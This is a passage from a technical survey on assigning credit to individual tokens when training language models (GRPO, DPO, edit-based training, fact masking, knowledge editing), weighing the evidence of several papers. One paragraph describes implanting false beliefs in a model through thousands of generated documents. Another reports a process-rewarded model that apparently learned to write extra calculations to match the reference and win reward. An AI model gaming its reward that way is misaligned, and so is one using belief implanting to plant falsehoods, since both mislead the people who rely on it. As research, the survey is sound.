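In the single-update tests, sparing the selected tokens made right answers gain more on every question, and the increase was much larger than from sparing the same number of random tokens. The effect on accuracy is less certain. The method improved the five-test average by 0.8 to 2.4 points across five training settings, but the largest gain came entirely from a test of 40 problems, on which the model solved five more. On MATH500, the method raised accuracy in three settings and lowered it in two.

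*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to models that use tools. Its theorem predicts that the harm grows when wrong answers resemble right ones, and when the model gave the wrong answers a low probability. A solution that is wrong because the model happened to sample one unlikely digit can meet both conditions.

### Training only where the model is undecided

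Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, instead chose tokens by the model's uncertainty, measured as the entropy of its next-token probabilities, H = −Σ p log p. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and high when it spreads its probability over many tokens.

Of the over one million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote on competition problems, about half had an entropy below 0.01 and only 20% had an entropy above 0.672. The high-entropy tokens were often words that open a new line of reasoning, such as "wait", "however" and "suppose", while the low-entropy ones were often word endings, pieces of code or parts of mathematical expressions.

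Wang and colleagues then trained on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. Compared with training on all tokens, this raised Qwen3-32B's score by 7.7 points on AIME 2024 and 11.0 on AIME 2025. The 14-billion-parameter model gained about 5 points on each, and the 8-billion-parameter model scored about the same either way. Training on the other 80% of tokens did much worse. So training can ignore most of an answer's tokens, at least for this kind of problem.

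Entropy shows where the model is uncertain, which is often not where it makes mistakes. With probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 for the possible digits in the factorisation, the entropy is 0.90, and the position would be in the top 20% by entropy. If the model instead gave the wrong digit, 7, a probability of 0.95 and the other two 0.04 and 0.01, the entropy would be 0.22, and training would skip the kind of error that most needs correcting. Ordinary GRPO would seldom fix that error either, because few of the attempts would contain the right digit.

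### Grading steps without locating the error

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, compared process and outcome rewards in a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained with GRPO on GSM8K. The outcome reward was 1 for a correct final answer. The process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched calculations in a reference solution, with a penalty for overlong solutions.

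| Reward | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Process only | 63.7% |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% |
| Half and half | 57.4% |
| Outcome only | 53.8% |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.3% |

The process reward behind the ten-point gap is one number per answer, and GRPO still gives every token in the answer the same credit. If one of three lines matches the reference, the solution scores 0.33, but the update doesn't show which line matched. The model does get a finer grade, and it gets a signal even when all five attempts in a group end in wrong answers, as long as some contain more correct steps than others. So although the gap seems to strongly support process supervision, it isn't evidence about locating errors.

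The comparison also rests on one training run per reward, so some of the differences may be chance. Contrary to the paper's abstract, the process-trained model's reasoning was not clearly better. On 45 test questions, the researchers counted 22% of its solutions as logically valid, compared with 40% for the outcome-trained model and 56% for the untrained one. It had probably learned to write many calculations to increase the chance of matching some.

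### Finding the relevant tokens by replaying the answer

To place a reward on particular tokens, a method needs some sign of which ones the reward depends on. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, get it from the information that the verifier uses to grade the answer, such as a reference solution or an error message. Their method, MRTPO, works as follows:

1. The model writes an answer, and a verifier scores it.
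2. The model reads the same answer again twice, once with the verifier's information added to the prompt and once without it.
3. At each token, the method measures how far apart the model's two sets of next-token probabilities are. The score q runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for completely different ones.
4. Each token's advantage is multiplied by 0.5 + 0.5 × q/q̄, where q̄ is the average score over the answer.

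Suppose the verifier's information is a reference solution that contains 2 × 2 × 3 × 7 × 13. At the crucial position, seeing the reference raises the model's probability for the 3 from 0.3 to perhaps 0.95. If the probability of the 7 falls from 0.6 to 0.03, q is 0.61 at that position. If q averages 0.25, the penalty on the 7 grows from −0.58 to −1.0, and the penalty on a token that the reference doesn't affect shrinks to −0.29. The correct lines are still penalized, because every token keeps at least half of its equal share of the penalty.

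Zhai and colleagues tested MRTPO on tasks with several rewards, including writing database queries in SQL. In one example, which is close to a near-identical pair, the query uses ">=" where it should use ">", and MRTPO puts most of the penalty on that comparison. In another, the query refers to a table called "telefone" when the real one is "phone".

The baseline was GDPO, a variant of GRPO that standardises each reward separately but still gives all tokens equal credit. With a 7-billion-parameter model, MRTPO raised average accuracy on six SQL tests from 71.6% to 73.2%. When Zhai and colleagues shuffled the weights among the tokens of each answer, accuracy dropped to 71.0%. This is good evidence that the gain came from how MRTPO distributed credit among the tokens. The TIS-DPO experiments lacked this control.

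The method raised scores on IFBench, a test of following unfamiliar instructions, by 2.4 points for one model and 3.2 for another. On tool use, final scores were close to the baseline, but models learned the required format much sooner. After 10 training steps, a small model produced the right format in 97% of cases, against 2% with GDPO. The replays made each training step 10% to 20% slower.

MRTPO still spreads a reward's score over far more than a single token. In the SQL task, 80% of the total score fell on 26% to 29% of the tokens. When an answer broke an instruction, only 7% to 18% of the score fell on the text that the checker reads. Some of the rest fell where required text was missing, such as the start of an answer that should have opened with a quotation mark.

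### Splitting a step's reward among its tokens

Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, start from an existing process reward model and divide each step's score among its tokens. They define a token's influence as the change in the score when a blank token takes its place. Testing every token that way would take too long, so they estimate all the influences at once from the reward model's gradient:

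influence ≈ (gradient of the score at the token) · (token's vector − blank token's vector)

If a step has score R and a token accounts for a share w of the step's total absolute influence, the token's reward is R × (1 + 0.5w). The method adds this reward to the ordinary GRPO advantage.

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy on seven mathematics tests was 48.0% with outcome rewards alone, 50.6% when every token also got its step's score, and 53.8% when that score was instead divided among the step's tokens. Dividing the score beat ordinary GRPO in all 40 reported combinations of model and test.

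Blaming the right tokens does not easily explain the last 3.2 points of the gain. Suppose the factorisation line scores −0.8 and the false 7 accounts for half of the influence. The 7 then gets −1.0 and an irrelevant token in the same line gets −0.8, so the method barely separates them. Halving the strength of the division left accuracy at 53.5%. The formula also ignores whether a token raised or lowered the step's score, so a correct 13 that raised a bad line's score could get as much extra penalty as the error. Taking the sign into account should have helped if the gain came from blaming the right tokens, but when Wu and colleagues tried it, accuracy fell to 52.6%. They suggest that the positive and negative parts were out of balance.

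The result also depends heavily on details that have little to do with the error. Accuracy ranged from 50.0% to 53.8% across three process reward models. Using an end-of-answer marker as the blank token lowered accuracy to 50.3%, slightly below the result without any division. A run with shuffled weights would show how much the positions matter, but Wu and colleagues don't report one.

### Writing the correction into the answer

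All of these methods raise or lower the probability of tokens that the model wrote itself. A penalty on the 7 doesn't tell the model to write 3, and the lost probability may go to some other digit. Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, supply the replacement. Their method, edit-based training, has five stages:

1. The model writes an answer.
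2. An editor, which can be a script or another model, finds the first point where the answer fails.
3. The editor proposes the smallest change that would repair it, and the first changed token replaces the model's own.
4. The model continues from the corrected text. If it simply returns to what it wrote before, the correction grows by another token.
5. The editor looks for the next failure, and the process repeats up to ten times. Answers that still fail are thrown away.

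The average correction is shorter than two tokens. Training raises the probability of only the corrected tokens. A second term in the training objective keeps the model's predictions on the text between corrections close to those of the original model.

For the factorisation, the main loss would be −log π(3 | text up to "2 × 2 ×"). This loss doesn't lower the probability of a rejected answer, so a small step on this example can't make the 3 less likely, whereas a DPO step can. But the rule for extending a correction would work badly here, because the right factorisation continues with the same "× 7 × 13" as the wrong one. When the repaired model produced those tokens, the method would treat them as a return to the mistake and extend the correction over them.

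Yakovleva and colleagues applied the method to instructions about how to reason rather than to arithmetic. They taught Qwen3-32B to follow instructions such as writing only in capitals, avoiding commas, using another language or staying under a word limit. Scripts made the simpler corrections and GPT-5 made the others. The offline version corrects one fixed set of answers before training, while the online version keeps correcting new answers as the model changes.

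| Test | Before | GRPO | Imitating edited answers | Imitating GPT-5 | Offline edits | Online edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained instructions | 13% | 64% | 40% | 92% | 87% | 97% |
| Same instructions, new kinds of prompt | 21% | 80% | 57% | 97% | 97% | 95% |
| Unseen instructions | 2% | 30% | 5% | 63% | 68% | 34% |
| IMO-AnswerBench (olympiad mathematics) | 61% | 60% | 61% | 43% | 57% | 59% |

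The most informative comparison is between offline edits and imitation of the edited answers, because both used the same texts. Training on the corrected tokens gave 87%, while training on the whole answers gave 40%. This is strong evidence for concentrating training on the correction, but it doesn't prove that the rest of the text was harmful. A few corrected tokens have almost no weight in an average over all the tokens in a long answer, so the model trained on whole answers may hardly have trained on the corrections.

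GRPO scored 64% overall, but its results varied widely between instructions. It reached 100% on reasoning in another language, which the model already did 44% of the time before training. It stayed at 0% on reasoning in JSON, which the untrained model never did, so GRPO presumably had no successful attempts to learn from. Online edits reached 95% on that instruction. With a second model, a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron, GRPO raised overall compliance from 8% to only 13%, while online edits raised it to 96%.

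Online edits did much worse than offline edits on unseen instructions, such as comparing two approaches before choosing one. Yakovleva and colleagues think online training came to focus on the last remaining failures in the six trained categories, while the offline data kept the full range of the model's original mistakes. Transfer also depends on the extra term that holds the rest of the text in place. Without it, the offline version's score on unseen instructions fell from 68% to 30%.

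The offline version lost 4 points of accuracy on olympiad problems and the online version lost 2, compared with 18 for imitating GPT-5. Short corrections seem to leave the model's other abilities mostly intact.

These results may not carry over to a wrong digit. A ban on commas applies the same way in every sentence, so a few corrections can teach the whole rule. But the 3 in this factorisation is right only because 3 divides 1092. Yakovleva and colleagues also write out a DPO version, with the correction as the preferred answer and the model's own tokens as the rejected one. This would train on near-identical pairs at the point of failure, but they don't test it.

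Another experiment came closer to correcting content. The model had to draft a reply, check it against a requirement and revise it if necessary, and the editor also corrected checks that missed a violation. Accuracy rose from 85% to 96% on prompts with one requirement of a kind used in training, but fell from 93% to 91% on kinds not used in training. The trained model detected and revised only 18% of the 631 drafts that broke a requirement, though 62% of those revisions worked.

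### Corrections from a reference solution

A script can't write the correction for hard mathematics, so Yang and colleagues have the model write it. In their method, Intervention Training (InT), the model checks its failed attempt step by step against a reference solution, picks out the first wrong step and writes a replacement for it. The replacement is typically under 200 tokens, in attempts that average nearly 7,000. Yang and colleagues discard replacements that contain the final answer.

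To see whether the replacements helped, the researchers took 334 olympiad-level problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed 128 times in a row. They sampled 32 continuations per problem from different starting points.

| Starting point | Successful continuations | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 0.10% | 40 |
| Just after the wrong step | 0.07% | 29 |
| Just before the wrong step | 0.07% | 31 |
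| After a replacement written without the reference | 0.17% | 47 |
| After a replacement written with the reference | 1.56% | 80 |
| After a larger model's replacement, with the reference | 2.87% | 101 |

When Yang and colleagues replaced the wrong step with the right one, success became about 20 times as likely, although it stayed rare. Removing the wrong step and letting the model try again made no difference. New attempts from just before a cliff token had often succeeded, but Yang and colleagues chose problems that the model had almost no chance of solving, so it needed to be given the right step.

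Some of the benefit may come from ideas in the reference solution that have little to do with the error. On a harder subset, Yang and colleagues compared replacements at the point of failure with hints given at the start, taken from the first third of the reference. Continuations succeeded 3.1% of the time with a replacement, slightly more than the 2.4% with a hint. With both, they succeeded 4.6% of the time.

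For training, they kept replacements that led to at least one success in 32 attempts, which left 1,076 problems. They fine-tuned the model on its own text up to the error, followed by the replacement, and left out everything after that. In a test on 235 problems, the model trained this way succeeded in 7.7% of attempts. Leaving out the text before the error reduced this to 2.9%, and including the text after the replacement reduced it to 2.3%.

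Yang and colleagues' explanation for the drop to 2.9% is that a correction is only useful if the model still writes the text that leads up to it. This seems consistent with edit-based training, which puts its main loss on the corrections alone but adds a term to preserve the surrounding text. Training on the model's own opening may serve the same purpose. In both methods, a correction on its own transferred poorly.

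After fine-tuning, the model went through 400 steps of GRPO. The last two tests in the table count a problem as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds.

| Training | IMO-AnswerBench | HMMT, November 2025 | AMO-Bench | Apex Shortlist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7 | 41.6 | 26.2 | 20.8 | 25.1 |
| GRPO only | 23.5 | 46.5 | 35.2 | 22.7 | 32.0 |
| Imitating reference solutions, then GRPO | 11.6 | 27.5 | 25.2 | 20.5 | 21.2 |
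| Rewriting whole solutions, then GRPO | 15.5 | 38.7 | 36.7 | 23.9 | 28.7 |
| InT, then GRPO | 25.6 | 49.8 | 36.2 | 28.2 | 34.9 |

The paper's headline result is a gain of nearly 14 points on IMO-AnswerBench. GRPO alone accounts for almost 12 of them, and InT adds about 2 on a selection of 40 problems. InT leads plain GRPO by 5.5 points in the paper's average, but that average includes the score on the training problems. Averaged over the four tests alone, the lead is 3.0 points.

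Imitating the reference solutions left the model worse than before any training, and having it rewrite whole solutions also did worse than plain GRPO. The short replacements were the only form of written correction that improved on plain GRPO. They also changed the model's text the least, and the model assigned them the highest probability of all the texts that Yang and colleagues tried. Lai and colleagues gave the same reason for preferring the model's own steps to GPT-4's corrections.

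InT depends on a worked solution to every training problem. Without one, the replacements succeeded about a ninth as often. Mathematics data sets often include solutions, and where they were missing, Yang and colleagues had Gemini write them. For the divisor problem, the reference solution would contain 2 × 2 × 3 × 7 × 13, and the model would only have to compare two lines to find its mistake. It could do this even if it were certain of the 7, in which case resampling would not reveal the mistake.

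## Experiments on correcting a single wrong fact

A model that writes 1092 = 2 × 2 × 7 × 7 × 13 can find the mistake by multiplying the factors, but it usually can't check a date this way. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked when George Orwell wrote *1984*. Its source document mentions only the publication date, so it answers 1949, but Orwell wrote the book in 1948. Changing the last digit fixes the answer, yet nothing in the text before that digit shows that it should be an 8. The model must either have learned the date in pretraining or learn it now.

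If the model sometimes writes the correct date, 1948, when asked the same question repeatedly, training on a preference pair only has to raise the probability of an answer it already gives. If it never writes 1948, training has to teach it the date, and likelihood displacement could make 1947 or 1950 more likely instead, since they look just as plausible.

### Marking the false part of an answer

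Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, collected corrections by hand. People read a model's answers about images, rewrote the false segments and left the rest alone. The 1,400 corrected answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments, and about one correction in six concerned a number. Each original and its correction formed a preference pair. In the DPO loss, the researchers replaced an answer's log-probability with a weighted average in which corrected tokens count five times as much as unchanged ones:

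score = (Σ log p over unchanged tokens + 5 × Σ log p over corrected tokens) / (number unchanged + 5 × number corrected)

Training reduced the share of answers in which human raters found a false statement from 74.7% to 55.5% on 146 test prompts. (The paper's headline reduction of 34.8% refers to false objects only.) Ordinary fine-tuning on questions about images accounted for half of this drop, bringing the rate to 65.1% on its own. Giving corrected tokens extra weight made little difference, as plain DPO on the same pairs reached 57.5%, a gap of about three answers, and produced fewer errors with numbers. The corrections seem to have mattered more, since 200 of them worked about as well as 2,200 pairs of answers that people had only ranked.

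Hand correction is slow, so in *Mask-DPO*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model mark each sentence of an answer as true or false. For each question, they sampled several answers from Llama-3.1-8B and took the one with the highest share of true sentences as the preferred answer and the one with the lowest as the rejected answer. They then trained with a DPO loss that counts only the true sentences of the preferred answer and the false sentences of the rejected one.

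Gu and colleagues trained on about 8,000 questions and tested on 177 questions about other topics. Leaving sentences out raised the share of true sentences from 49.2% to 77.5%, compared with 68.4% for plain DPO. The model that judged these sentences had also marked the training data, so they added a separate checker, FactScore. It found that the share of true facts rose from 19.4% to 25.6%, while plain DPO reached 23.4%. This reduced the advantage over plain DPO from nine points to two.

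A model can't learn the facts about one topic from questions about another, so something else must have carried over. In a further test on biographies, the share of claims that were true rose from 30.3% to 39.4%. But the average biography contained fewer claims of both kinds, with true ones falling from 16.8 to 12.2 and false ones from 31.6 to 15.2. The model had mostly learned to leave out claims that were likely to be false.

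Gu and colleagues argue that training changed the model's knowledge itself, because the trained model still led by 94% to 81% when they picked the best of 256 answers from each model. But the score is a share, so a model that makes fewer and safer claims would also stay ahead. Training on topics close to the test topics gave 73.4%, against 68.9% for distant ones, which is a better sign that knowledge was involved.

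Masking by sentence is still too coarse to isolate a wrong date. If the rejected answer says that George Orwell wrote *1984* in 1949, the loss lowers the probability of "George Orwell" as well as that of the year.

In *BALTO*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) narrowed the penalty to the false tokens, which made up only 2.8% of an average answer to questions about financial documents. In the false claim that revenue fell by 11.4%, for example, only "11.4%" gets an advantage of −1. Tokens in true claims share a positive advantage equal in total size to the penalty, and all other tokens get zero.

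When Li and colleagues penalised only the exact false words, the share of Qwen3-8B's answers without a false claim rose from 34.6% to 92.5%. When they penalised the whole false claim, the share reached only 82.4% and the answers were less informative. This is the most direct evidence here that marking the exact words helps, although penalising a longer span also increases the matching reward for true claims. Wrongly penalising a fifth of the true tokens did more damage than missing a fifth of the false ones. The correct figures were in the documents, so the model could learn to copy them, which means the experiment tests careful reading more than memory.

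Even this method made answers less informative. By the researchers' measure, only 57.9% of the trained model's answers kept enough of the information in the original model's answers. *Beyond Saying Less* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in image descriptions. A score out of 100 that combines accuracy and coverage fell from 64.2 to 51.4 under GRPO with one advantage for the whole answer. The paper's own method, which rewards or penalises each part of a sentence separately, reached 78.7. The share of objects that the model mentioned rose from 50.5% to 69.6%, and its rate of false mentions fell from 11.8% to 9.4%. But the method also discourages vagueness directly by penalising parts that name no object, so separate credit may not explain the whole gain.

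### Reward models for facts

All these methods need something that can recognise a false statement. Ma and colleagues collected 93,322 sentences from answers to search queries, and annotators marked 13% of them as incorrect. They judged separately whether a sentence agreed with the source documents and whether it was true. The two judgments can differ, as with the answer "1949", which agrees with its source but is wrong.

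The researchers then trained a reward model to make the same two judgments, with written reasoning in between. Its F1 score for finding incorrect sentences was 0.34, and further reinforcement learning raised this slightly. A model trained on sentence labels alone scored 0.32, and one trained on whole-answer labels scored 0.26. Sentence labels helped, but even the best model was unreliable at finding factual errors.

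When used alone as a reward for training another model, it had a small effect, raising the number of fully correct answers on 94 difficult questions from 48 to 50. A second reward, for usefulness, gave 53 on its own. When Ma and colleagues combined the two rewards, the number rose to 59.

### The fact or the wording

A model that now writes 1948 may have learned the date, or it may have learned only a new ending for one sentence. Researchers in knowledge editing, who change single facts in a trained model, have developed tests to tell which. Cohen, Biran and colleagues illustrate their tests in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) with an invented fact, that the musician Prince had a brother called Nicholas Carminowe. The last column of the table gives AlphaEdit's accuracy on each kind of question over 100 other edits, as reported in *SUIT* (2025).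 AlphaEdit is a method that adjusts selected weights directly.

| What the question tests | Example after the edit | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|
| Another name for the subject | Prince Roger Nelson's siblings now include Carminowe | 100% |
| Logical consequence | Carminowe's siblings include Prince | 21% |
| A further fact about the new answer | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's | 48% |
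| An indirect description of the subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe | 0% |
| Other correct answers | Tyka Nelson is still a sibling | 100% |
| Other facts about the subject | Prince's mother stays the same | 60% |

The edit carried over perfectly to another name but not at all to an indirect description, which suggests that it attached the new answer to the name. The models could often draw the missing conclusions when the new fact was in the prompt. When Cohen and colleagues supplied it that way and left the weights unchanged, LLaMA, an early open model from Meta, scored 29 points higher on average than after a direct edit.

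More recent editing methods still have both problems. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, tested five of them on an older model, GPT-J. On average, the methods changed 62.5% of the related facts that should have changed and 64.7% of those that should have stayed the same.

*Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Adapted Direct Preference Optimization* (Rozner, Battash and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of DPO, a preference training method, for the same purpose as direct edits. In its example, the edit replaces the model's own answer for the birthplace of the footballer Lionel Messi, "Rosario, Argentina", with a false one, "Milan, Italy". Ordinary DPO would lower the probability of "Argentina" after "Rosario", which could damage the true association between the city and its country.

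Rozner and colleagues instead use the model's own predictions as the rejected tokens, with each prediction based on the preceding text of the new fact. After "Milan", the model predicts "Italy", which matches the new fact, so the gradients for the country cancel and only the city provides a training signal.

After a series of such edits to Llama-3-8B, the model gave the new answer to 88% of direct and reworded questions on one data set. It answered 49% of questions about related facts correctly and scored 40% for leaving unrelated facts unchanged. Fine-tuning a single layer also scored 88% on direct and reworded questions, but only 30% on related facts and 5% on unrelated ones. The contrast with the old answer may have helped, but the methods also differ in other ways. For both methods, success on reworded questions is weak evidence that the correction reached related facts.

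Training on much more varied text can implant a fact more deeply. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught Llama-3.3-70B false facts, for example that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They trained it on 40,000 generated documents per fact, including news articles and textbook passages, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The model then used 450°F in code for a smart oven and factored it into estimates of what bakeries spend on maintenance. Its replies usually still supported such facts when another model generated arguments against them. AlphaEdit failed these tests. Training on different kinds of documents worked better than training on paraphrases.

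The method was less reliable for facts that contradict basic science, such as a false law of gravity. A true correction should be easier to implant, since it agrees with the rest of the model's training data. But one preference pair about one sentence is far less data than 40,000 documents.

### Teaching facts that are new to the model

Training a model on new facts can make it worse at recalling facts it already knew. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated and extended a 2024 experiment by Gekhman and others. They asked a model each question 20 times with different examples in the prompt, and counted a fact as known if the model was always right and unknown if it was never right. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts of each kind and tested it on other facts it had known.

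Accuracy on those other facts rose to 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. In a run without unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) notes that models also tend to learn new facts more slowly than facts that fit what they already know.

Kaplan and colleagues attributed the loss of existing knowledge to similarity between names. They taught the model the countries of invented places, some with names made from real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others with random codes for names. After 10,000 facts, accuracy on real places fell by 10.3 points with the city-like names and 2.1 points with the codes. After a million facts, it fell by 39 points with the city-like names and at most 4 with the codes. After learning that Bergadena is in Greece,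 the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. A correction about a real person or city would presumably carry the same risk, since real names resemble one another.

Most of the damage can be avoided. When the researchers added a penalty for moving away from the predictions of an earlier copy of the model, it shrank from 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. DPO's reference model plays a related role, but DPO measures drift only on the two answers in each pair.

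In these experiments, "hallucination" means a wrong answer to a question the model used to get right, which is closer to forgetting than to invention. One run by Gu and colleagues bears more directly on invention. The model wrote the preferred answers with a reference document in its prompt and the rejected ones without it. After training, it wrote nearly twice as many true sentences as before but almost three times as many false ones, and its score fell from 49.2% to 39.4%. They attribute this to the mismatch between the prompts. The model may also have learned to write as if it had a document to rely on.

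According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), even a little training data can markedly increase hallucination when everything in one category of knowledge is new to the model.

### Preferring "I don't know"

If the model has never learned the date, a developer could train it to prefer "I don't know" to "1949" instead of teaching it 1948. Ordinary rewards work against this because, as *TIAR* (2026) points out, scoring answers only as right or wrong encourages guessing. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and admitting ignorance earns *a*, then a model whose guess has probability *p* of being right scores better on average by guessing whenever *p* is greater than *a*. When *a* is zero, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance.

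*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) applies a similar rule to each claim in a long answer. The reward is 1 − ε for a true claim and −ε for a false one, so making a claim with less than an ε chance of being true lowers the expected reward. Each reward applies only to the tokens of its claim.

The danger in raising a is that the model can learn to give up before it has found answers it could have remembered. *KARL* (2026) calls this an "abstention trap". If a model gets a question right 10% of the time, 43% of groups of eight attempts will contain no right answer. When seven of the eight are wrong and one is "I don't know", GRPO gives the "I don't know" an advantage of +2.65, whether a is 0.1 or 0.9, because it divides by the standard deviation. Still, *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for admitting ignorance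 reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

None of these experiments compares the two corrections on the same unknown facts. The evidence favours testing whether the model can recall the fact before choosing a correction, for instance by asking the question 20 times, as Kaplan and colleagues did. If some of the answers include 1948, preferring "I don't know" would train the model to withhold a date it can recall. If none do, preferring "I don't know" avoids teaching a new fact, though the model still can't answer the question. A vaguer answer such as "in the 1940s" might be better than either, if the model can recall the decade.

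## Whether trained models put the blame on the wrong token

Mask-DPO and BALTO both train on labels that mark which sentences or words are false. Plain DPO uses only one label for the whole answer, but the trained model still yields a score for every token, so researchers can check whether the false tokens score lowest. The first such check looked promising. Most later checks are larger but measure something slightly different.

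### A score for each token

The score is the token's implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref). Computing it takes one pass of the policy and one of the reference model over a finished answer. With β at 0.1, if training lowers the probability of the first 7 in the factorisation of 1092 from 0.6 to 0.3, the 7 scores −0.069. If training raises the probability of the 3 from 0.3 to 0.6, the 3 scores +0.069.

These scores measure how much training changed a token's probability, not whether the token is true. A false token that already had a probability of 0.01 scores zero if training leaves it there. A token that drops from 0.001 to 0.0005 scores −0.069, the same as the 7, although the model's behaviour has hardly changed. Unlikely tokens can therefore get large scores from tiny changes in probability, whereas a token that drops from 0.99 to 0.98 scores only −0.001.

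Even ideal training may not single out the false token. In the earlier example of a best possible policy, the second 7 was the error, but it scored zero.

Rafailov and colleagues proved that such scores can represent any pattern of credit over tokens. They also displayed the scores for Pythia 2.8B, a small open model they had trained with DPO on preferences between whole summaries of Reddit posts. One summary describes a job applicant who named a salary of 38k to 45k and was offered 38k for an entry-level position. The researchers made a copy that changed the offer to 250k and the job to a management position, then coloured every token by its score.

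The wrong salary and the wrong job level scored noticeably lower, while the other tokens scored about the same in both versions. The second error still stood out, so the model had not simply marked down everything after the first.

This display shows that labels on whole answers can leave low scores on the erroneous words, but not how often that happens or why. 250k is presumably an unlikely figure in a summary of a post about 38k, and an equally unlikely but true figure might also have received a low score. Rafailov and colleagues called their observations qualitative and asked for a larger study.

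They did run one indirect quantitative test. In their theory, searching for the text that is most likely under the trained policy amounts to searching for high reward. Keeping the five best partial summaries at each step raised the win rate against the human-preferred summaries by 10% to 15%, as judged by GPT-4. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell. The scores evidently contain useful information about quality, but they can also favour length, and the test did not measure whether they show where an error is.

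### Scores from a loss that knows where the answers differ

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pair-wise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, compared token scores from DPO with those from their own method, BMC. BMC first has GPT-4 edit the rejected answer, using the preferred answer as a guide, and the edited version becomes the new preferred answer. It then compares the two texts and gives every token that differs a larger weight in the DPO loss:

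weight = 1 + min(1/p, δ)

Here p is the policy's current probability for the token, and δ is a cap that worked best at about 3. All other tokens have a weight of 1. In the factorisation pair, a 3 with probability 0.3 would get a weight of 4, and a 7 with probability 0.6 would get a weight of 2.67. The tokens in the shared ending "× 7 × 13" would each keep a weight of 1.

Their display uses a held-out question asking for the first number after sorting 5, 13, 99, 1 and 22 in descending order. DPO's scores were nearly uniform across both answers, although several wrong tokens, including a "13", scored lower. BMC's scores were higher on important words such as "descending order" and clearly lower on the wrong tokens. DPO looks worse here than in the Reddit example, but this is again only one example, and BMC had the advantage of training with the differences marked.

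Across the whole held-out set, the preferred answer had the higher total score in 73.6% of pairs after BMC and 72.2% after DPO. The average margin was 0.74 after BMC and 0.54 after DPO. Both results measure ranking, and a model can rank a pair correctly while giving credit to the wrong tokens, so neither supports the claim about tokens.

On four mathematics tests, Llama-2-7B averaged 48.3% after DPO and 49.6% after BMC. Training on the edited pairs with the ordinary loss gave 49.1%, and using the weights with the original pairs gave 48.8%. Jiang and colleagues also had a language model rate how much each token helped or harmed the answer, and used those ratings as weights. That gave 48.2%, no better than DPO, so marking tokens doesn't always help.

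In a side measurement, they grouped neighbouring wrong tokens into spans and found that the first token of a wrong span usually had a low probability, while the later ones had much higher probabilities. They take this as a sign that the model recognises where the undesired text begins, but they measured it during DPO training on the same pairs, which directly lowers the first wrong token's probability. Whatever the cause, this matters for every test in this section, because errors tend to begin at surprising tokens and many of them could be found with a score based only on surprise.

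### Scores that move during training

Both displays show a model at one moment. In *Se-DPO*, Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) followed the scores through a whole DPO run, training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 2,000 preference pairs and tracking 200 examples over 15 checkpoints. At each checkpoint they ranked the tokens by the size of their implicit reward, ignoring its sign. The highest-ranked tokens early in training overlapped by only 56% with those at the end. If these are the top fifth of tokens, as in their charts, the overlap expected by chance is 20%.

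Some movement in the ranking is unavoidable, because every score starts at zero and the first small changes are mostly noise. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this explains an earlier finding that implicit rewards give too much importance to punctuation and line breaks. In their run, the ranking settled gradually, though a ranking can settle on the wrong tokens. They also measured settling by each checkpoint's agreement with the final one, which has to reach 100% when the final checkpoint is compared with itself.

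The entropy of the reference model's predictions at a position correlated at 0.86 with how much the token's score varied over the second half of training. Scores are therefore noisier where the reference model is unsure what comes next, and a large score there is weak evidence of anything.

The paper's method, Se-DPO, uses both quantities to weight the loss. If the noise at each token is independent, the ideal weight is proportional to the size of the token's true reward divided by the variance of the noise. A very small network learns to approximate this weight from the current score and the reference entropy, and updates the token weights throughout training. These token weights changed even more than the raw scores did, with an overlap of 33.6% between early and late training.

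With Llama-3-8B, Se-DPO won 50.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, against 40.8% for DPO and 41.2% for weights frozen early in training. Its answers were longer, but it still led DPO by nine points after a correction for length. On MT-Bench, another chat test, it averaged 6.9, against 8.2 for DPO. In a second run with a different source of preference labels, its lowest scores were in the subjects where one wrong token matters most: 3.9 out of 10 for mathematics, 4.5 for reasoning and 4.6 for coding. It scored at least 8.1 in every other category. Giving more weight to the tokens that the model already credits seems to improve chat but not to teach the model which digit is wrong.

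### Sensitivity to wording

A correction should carry over when the same error appears in different words. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* by comparing two ways of scoring an answer. An explicit reward model, the usual kind, adds a small layer that scores the hidden state after the whole answer. An implicit reward model is a DPO-trained policy that scores the answer by its implicit reward. Both can start from the same language model and use the same preference pairs and loss.

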